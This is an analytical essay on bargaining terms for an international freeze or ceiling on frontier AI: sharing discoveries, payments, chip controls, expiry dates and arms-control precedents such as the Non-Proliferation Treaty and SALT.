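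## Terms that could make an early trigger acceptable to those behind

States and firms that are behind may be unable to tell why a leader wants an early trigger, but they can ask for terms that would make it worth accepting whatever the motive. Countries that were behind have won such terms before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them help with nuclear energy, and the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and later a fund to help them do so.

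### Trading discoveries for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a similar bargain for AI in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites and helps countries run them safely.

In the model, two states build up stocks of knowledge about basic AI, the kind with immediate uses in business and defence, and one state starts ahead. In each period a state either pays 1 to do research or does none. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit to the state's stock, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. At some level of knowledge that nobody knows in advance, the next discovery is transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance of power. The race ends when one state makes this discovery. That state then receives a prize in every later period, and the other incurs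 a penalty in every later period.

States also earn income from their knowledge each period. The leader earns α from a unit that only it has, and each state earns α/2 from a unit that both have. When the leader shares a unit, it therefore loses α/2 per period, and the laggard gains the same amount.

Without a deal, the two states usually race. The laggard either continues to the end or drops out once it has fallen far enough behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery. A leader that starts two discoveries ahead therefore stays two ahead. It keeps its newest work, including transformative AI if it develops it. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

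The leader becomes certain of finishing first, while the laggard gives up the prize but gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is trying out new designs and the laggard receives designs that the leader has already tested. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a state that does research imposes an expected accident loss of 0.25 per period on itself and on its rival. If the laggard stops, it saves 1.25 per period and the leader saves 0.25.

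### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In the same example, each unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period, the winner's prize is 1 and the loser's penalty is 4. If the laggard is one unit behind, it refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning. If the laggard is three or more units behind, it would accept, but the leader refuses because the leader will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Both accept only when the gap is two units.

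High stakes make this middle range possible. If the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard accepts a trigger at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has little to lose from a race. A larger penalty makes the leader willing to accept a trigger for the sake of certainty even when it is further ahead.

The result also depends on how profitable basic AI is. If it earns little, a distant laggard gives up on its own, so a wide gap prevents a race. If it earns a great deal, no gap suits both states, and no deal is possible. The narrow middle range appears between these cases, when discoveries are frequent but any one is unlikely to be the breakthrough. A unit of knowledge doesn't correspond to a fixed number of months, so nobody can say whether the current American lead falls inside the range.

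A smaller prize can slow a race even without a deal. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing labs and compares their racing speed with the speed they would choose together. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 percent of the gap if each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others, and 39 percent if the labs take that danger into account. Those figures assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and they fall to 69 and 20 percent if that chance is 25 percent. An agreement to divide the winnings could therefore reduce the pressure to race, although in Stafford and Trager's model it would also make the leader less eager to share discoveries.

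Stafford and Trager find an example of their middle range in the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the superpowers had agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within years then held out for peaceful nuclear technology, and the superpowers began adding it to the text in the second half of 1967. Dane Swango, whom they cite, doubts that this was a real trade, because the United States had not committed itself to helping members and was willing to help some non-members. But he accepts that non-nuclear states demanded something in return for joining.

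### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in installments, the gap widens because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none.

If the laggard would give up the race once it was five units behind, it could no longer threaten to resume at that point, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard four units behind knows that the next discovery will end its income, so it resumes while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at four. The same reasoning rules out payments at three and at two, so states that start two units apart never make a deal.

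Sharing keeps the gap the same, so after ten years the laggard can rejoin the race as easily as on the first day, and the leader has as much reason as before to keep its promise. Payments work in some cases, including some where sharing fails. One example is when discoveries are so rare that the laggard can count on a long income. Payments are most likely to fail when basic AI advances quickly and transformative AI is still far away.

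### When the two sides cannot watch each other

*The IAEA Solution* also claims that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. Stafford and Trager tested this with two variations of the model.

In one scenario, the laggard can do research secretly while still collecting the leader's discoveries. Using what it finds would expose the cheating, as would an accident. Cheating can be worthwhile if transformative AI may be close. If the breakthrough is probably many periods away, or accidents are likely or damaging, the laggard is better off keeping its word, even without monitoring.

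In the other variation, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so the leader shares on a timetable, such as one unit every five periods. A leader that makes discoveries in 40 percent of periods will go five periods without one about 8 percent of the time. If this happens when the gap has closed, the leader has nothing to share. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, and the race begins. Stafford and Trager still find conditions under which such a deal holds, but in each variation only one side is unable to observe the other. A deal between two governments that could both cheat unseen would be harder to keep.

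### From the model to a halt

Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard stops and the leader continues, so it is closer to a grandfathered trigger with compensation than to a halt for everyone. In their model, the danger comes from accidents on the way to transformative AI, and the winner simply benefits from it. The model therefore fits a leader that wants to win better than it fits one that fears losing control of what it builds.

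If both sides stopped at an early trigger, the leader would make no new discoveries and could share only its existing lead. A leader six units ahead that handed over one unit a year would have nothing left to offer after six years, and the freeze would then hold both sides at the same level. This could suit both sides, because the laggard would catch up without racing and the leader could stop the transfers if it caught the laggard cheating. But after the last transfer, the leader would need another way to punish a violation.

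Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also combines a pause with sharing. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the two countries would declare their computing facilities and stop all new training, then negotiate for a long time before resuming. After that, every frontier company would have to open-source its algorithms. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, adds that the companies would have to give access to their models.

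According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed technology sharing, among other things, in Shanghai in July 2025, along with a World AI Cooperation Organization. The institute thinks the new organisation matters more to Beijing than the other proposals, which it calls familiar. A leading state could test that view by offering to share technology through an existing body.

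### A right to catch up

A right to advance to the ceiling takes away the leader's lead in models, but it may be of little use to a laggard that lacks the means to get there. AI Futures Project estimates that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that had stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that for both numbers to be right, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from ideas that spread from the leader. That source runs out as the gap closes. A laggard might therefore ask for both permission to reach the ceiling and a date by which the leader will help it do so.

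The leader could also stop first. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. China could then see that American companies were actually restrained before it made its own commitment.

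Catching up also makes an agreement harder to police. Gan looks at how long a country has to respond when its rival secretly resumes development. This time shrinks during a pause because chips keep accumulating, so a secret project that starts later overtakes the frozen frontier sooner. In his example, the response time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap has not changed. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster, and eventually the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, that happens nearly 19 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months.

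Two countries at the same level have less warning, because any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead. Gan's agreement would hold for only about 12 months if a violator needed a 12-month lead to win decisively, and it could not hold at all if a six-month lead were enough. The trailing country's demand for equality therefore conflicts with both sides' need for time to react.

These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring extends his main agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Gan also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause, although in his scenario the original leader would still reach the most advanced level first after a scheduled restart. The direction of the result, which is more reliable than the numbers,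 suggests that the laggard should catch up no faster than inspections improve.

### Rolling back the leader's models

The leader could instead move down to the laggard's level by deleting or locking away its best models. This would immediately end its lead in models without giving the laggard any new ability. The leader would lose the revenue from those models, and its army and industry could no longer use them.

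A leader that fears the technology has its own reason to consider a rollback. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms, with a risk of disaster that depends on how far the best existing system is ahead of safety. Stopping development leaves that system in place, so the danger continues until safety catches up. Firms in the model can pause but cannot roll back. If they could, a rollback would remove some of the danger immediately.

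Waiting also removes some of the danger. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger of a system at any given level to about 36 percent of what it was. A rollback would therefore help most at the start of a halt, when the leader has had the least time to make its models safe.

The laggard could never be sure that the leader had deleted every copy of its models. A leader with customers who depend on the deleted models would also face pressure at home to restore them. A leader might be more willing to seal its models in a vault under joint guard than to delete them, since it could recover them if the laggard cheated. But the laggard would then have to worry about who controlled the vault.

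### Access to the leader's systems

Under a freeze, the laggard's companies and hospitals could use the leader's models without learning how to build them. Stafford and Trager mention such access as another possible form of compensation. It would cost the leader little and might earn it money, provided the laggard did not train its own models on their outputs.

But access has the same weakness as regular payments, because the leader can withdraw it once the laggard can no longer compete. A government can also cut it off for reasons unrelated to the agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* reports that the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. A Chinese hospital with a treaty right to use those models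 would presumably have lost access too.

Copies running on servers in the laggard's own country would be harder for the leader to switch off. They would also be easier to steal or retrain, so allowing them would come close to sharing the model itself. As a compromise, the leader could guarantee a long notice period before cutting off access, giving the laggard time to prepare substitutes.

### Relief from chip controls

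China would probably value chips more than access, because it could keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. For the same reason, the leader could lose more by relaxing chip controls than by making any other concession. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports that Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called an earlier decision to loosen the controls "nuts" because it gave away the American advantage. In an article with Tal Feldman that Brookings discusses, Sullivan also argues that the right policy depends largely on whether AI is about to accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. An agreed ceiling would make it level off, so extra chips would be less dangerous than in an open race for as long as the ceiling held.

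Gan's figures suggest that giving a follower as much computing power as the leader would be too much relief. A follower six months behind would then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would add only 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving the rate at which ideas spread to it would add almost three. A leader might therefore prefer to concede a modest supply of chips and guard its methods more closely.

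The value of this concession also depends on how well the controls work. The Australian Institute points out that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making advanced phone chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. If such progress continued, relief would give China only what it would soon have made for itself. Anthropic calls the controls incredibly successful and says that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes. If Anthropic is right, the United States would give up a significant advantage by granting China relief. Delivering a small batch of chips after each successful inspection would limit the loss if China cheated, but Washington could use the schedule to keep asking China for more.

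### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how much the side that is behind can lose. If a freeze ends after two years unless both sides renew it, the leader cannot use it to make a temporary advantage permanent. A leader that wants the freeze to keep rivals behind loses much of what it wanted, and a leader that wants it for safety risks having to resume development before it knows how to do so safely.

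A short agreement is also easier to enforce. Near the end of a pause, a violator has too little time to overtake the leader before development resumes. On Gan's figures, monitoring could deter violations for the first 19 months, and during the next six or so, a secret project would not have time to reach the frontier before the pause ended. A pause of about 25 months might therefore hold throughout, though a violator could still narrow the gap.

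If a freeze has a known expiry date, the restart is dangerous because both sides could stockpile chips and data for it. A laggard might do better if the freeze became a common ceiling when it expired, because it would then have time to catch up instead of having to compete from behind again.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be first

Two equal rivals could agree on a trigger before they know which of them will reach it first. If each has an even chance of being 6 points ahead or 6 points behind when the freeze begins, neither expects a net gain or loss, and both have reason to sign if the trigger reduces the danger at all. Once one side is 90 percent likely to be ahead, the other expects to be 4.8 points behind on average and will want compensation.

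It is too late for the two governments to agree on a trigger for today's models before knowing who is ahead, since both know roughly where they stand. They may still be able to do so for an ability that needs a method nobody has found, although the country with more chips would be more likely to develop it first. By agreeing early, that country would give up bargaining power it could expect to have later.

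Not knowing who is ahead can affect the race as well as the negotiations. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between states that must choose between safety and speed in developing a dangerous military technology. They find that information about rivals can reduce or increase the risk. States have less reason to hurry if they learn that they are far apart, and one that is far behind may give up on winning. If they learn that they are close, they may take more chances. Concealing a close race could therefore make it safer, but inspectors enforcing a trigger would have to reveal it.

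Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that uncertainty about a technology, together with unequal capacities, makes international regulation harder. Governments that negotiate a trigger before they know who will be first may also not know what the danger will look like. They could agree on a vague trigger and then argue about its meaning once the leader is known.

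### Spreading the danger and rewarding a rival

Most of these concessions carry a risk that a plain freeze avoids, because they help a second country reach a level that only one had reached before. That country may guard its models badly or use them against the leader. If each of two countries at the ceiling has a 5 percent chance of breaking out in a given year, the chance that at least one will is nearly 10 percent. Plan A, as Buteau describes it in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, would let many companies and countries catch up near the frontier. Friedman's objection that Washington would reject the terms Beijing wants is partly about this danger and partly about rewarding a rival.

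Nuclear history gives the objection some support. Stafford and Trager cite studies which suggest that countries receiving civil nuclear help became more likely to seek and eventually acquire weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test in 1974, most major suppliers began to require membership before helping. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that scholars still disagree about whether the arrangement as a whole has done more harm than good.

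The objection to sharing is weaker when the trigger is early, because a laggard that reaches a ceiling far below the dangerous level does not yet have a dangerous system. Sharing still shortens the laggard's breakout time, so the drafters need to set the ceiling low enough to leave time to stop either country from building a dangerous system. A lower ceiling therefore makes sharing easier to defend, although it also makes a laggard more suspicious of the leader.

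The laggard may also develop the capability anyway. If it is six months behind and still advancing, refusing to share delays it by months, while a deal might put inspectors in its data centres for years. This argument holds only if the inspections can detect secret training. If they can't, the leader has shared its knowledge in return for a promise it cannot verify.

A leader could begin by sharing safety methods. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. In Gan's model, an agreement that commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. It also makes cooperation more valuable, so the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. Gan assumes that safety knowledge does not help anyone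 build stronger models. In practice, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so sharing it would still help the rival to some extent.

Wider openness could help both countries find dangers. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports Plan A partly because researchers could see what was alarming in each other's work and stop doing it. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that in the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides what counts as alarming. A laggard could end up opening its research to a leader with more influence over what to ban.

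None of these replies would persuade a leader whose main aim is to keep its rival weak. Any other leader would be giving help in exchange for the rival's restraint, and could make each instalment depend on the result of the last inspection. The rival should want instalments too, as long as they are large enough to keep it able to resume development if the leader stops helping.

### Accepting a small disadvantage

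A laggard might accept a freeze without any of these concessions if it expected to do worse in an open race. Suppose the freeze would leave it 6 points behind, while a race would leave it either level or 20 points behind. If it thinks it has a 30 percent chance of drawing level, a race would leave it 14 points behind on average, so it should prefer the freeze. It should refuse only if it thinks its chance of drawing level is above 70 percent.

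In January 1964, when the United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on strategic weapons. The Soviet Union refused and kept building. By November 1969, when the two countries began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), it had roughly as many land-based missiles as the United States. Some supporters of an AI slowdown are therefore mostly wrong when they cite SALT as a precedent in which the Soviet Union was slightly behind and accepted a freeze that locked in a small American advantage.

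The interim agreement of May 1972 froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. The United States therefore accepted a fixed disadvantage in launchers. It had added none since 1967, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued for accepting a small disadvantage, telling members of Congress that the gap would only widen without an agreement.

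The United States could accept having fewer launchers because it had more bombers and about twice as many warheads, which the agreement did not limit. The Soviet Union started deploying missiles with several warheads in the mid-1970s, so the American advantage shrank. The five-year limit on the agreement made the imbalance easier to accept, but Congress still demanded equal numbers in any later treaty.

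The treaty on missile defences that the two countries signed on the same day is a better precedent for a worried laggard. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, but the United States had more advanced technology and was building its own system. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on defences in 1967. By 1972 his government had accepted them, probably in part because it feared losing an open competition. The treaty set the same low limit for both countries, two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

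China could accept a fixed disadvantage in models more easily if an agreement left it free to use its strengths in manufacturing and applications. If it also had to accept a disadvantage in chips, it would be in a weaker position than either superpower was in 1972.

The table assumes an early trigger, working inspections and a leader that is ahead in both models and chips.

| | Freeze in place | Ceiling with a right to catch up | Ceiling with sharing |
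|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the lead | The gap in models stays | The gap in models closes at the laggard's own speed, and the gap in chips stays | The gap in models closes on an agreed timetable, and the gap in chips stays |
| Effect on safety | Both stop at once, and the leader has more time to answer a violation by the laggard | The laggard keeps developing for a while, and both later have less time to answer a violation | The laggard repeats fewer accidents and can adopt better safety methods, but dangerous knowledge may spread |
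| Leader's reason to sign | It keeps its lead and reduces the danger | It fears disaster more than the loss of its lead in models | It can tie each transfer to inspections and stop if the laggard cheats |
| Laggard's reason to sign | It expects to fall further behind in an open race | It can reach the same level as the leader | It reaches that level sooner and at less cost, and can resume the race if the leader stops sharing |
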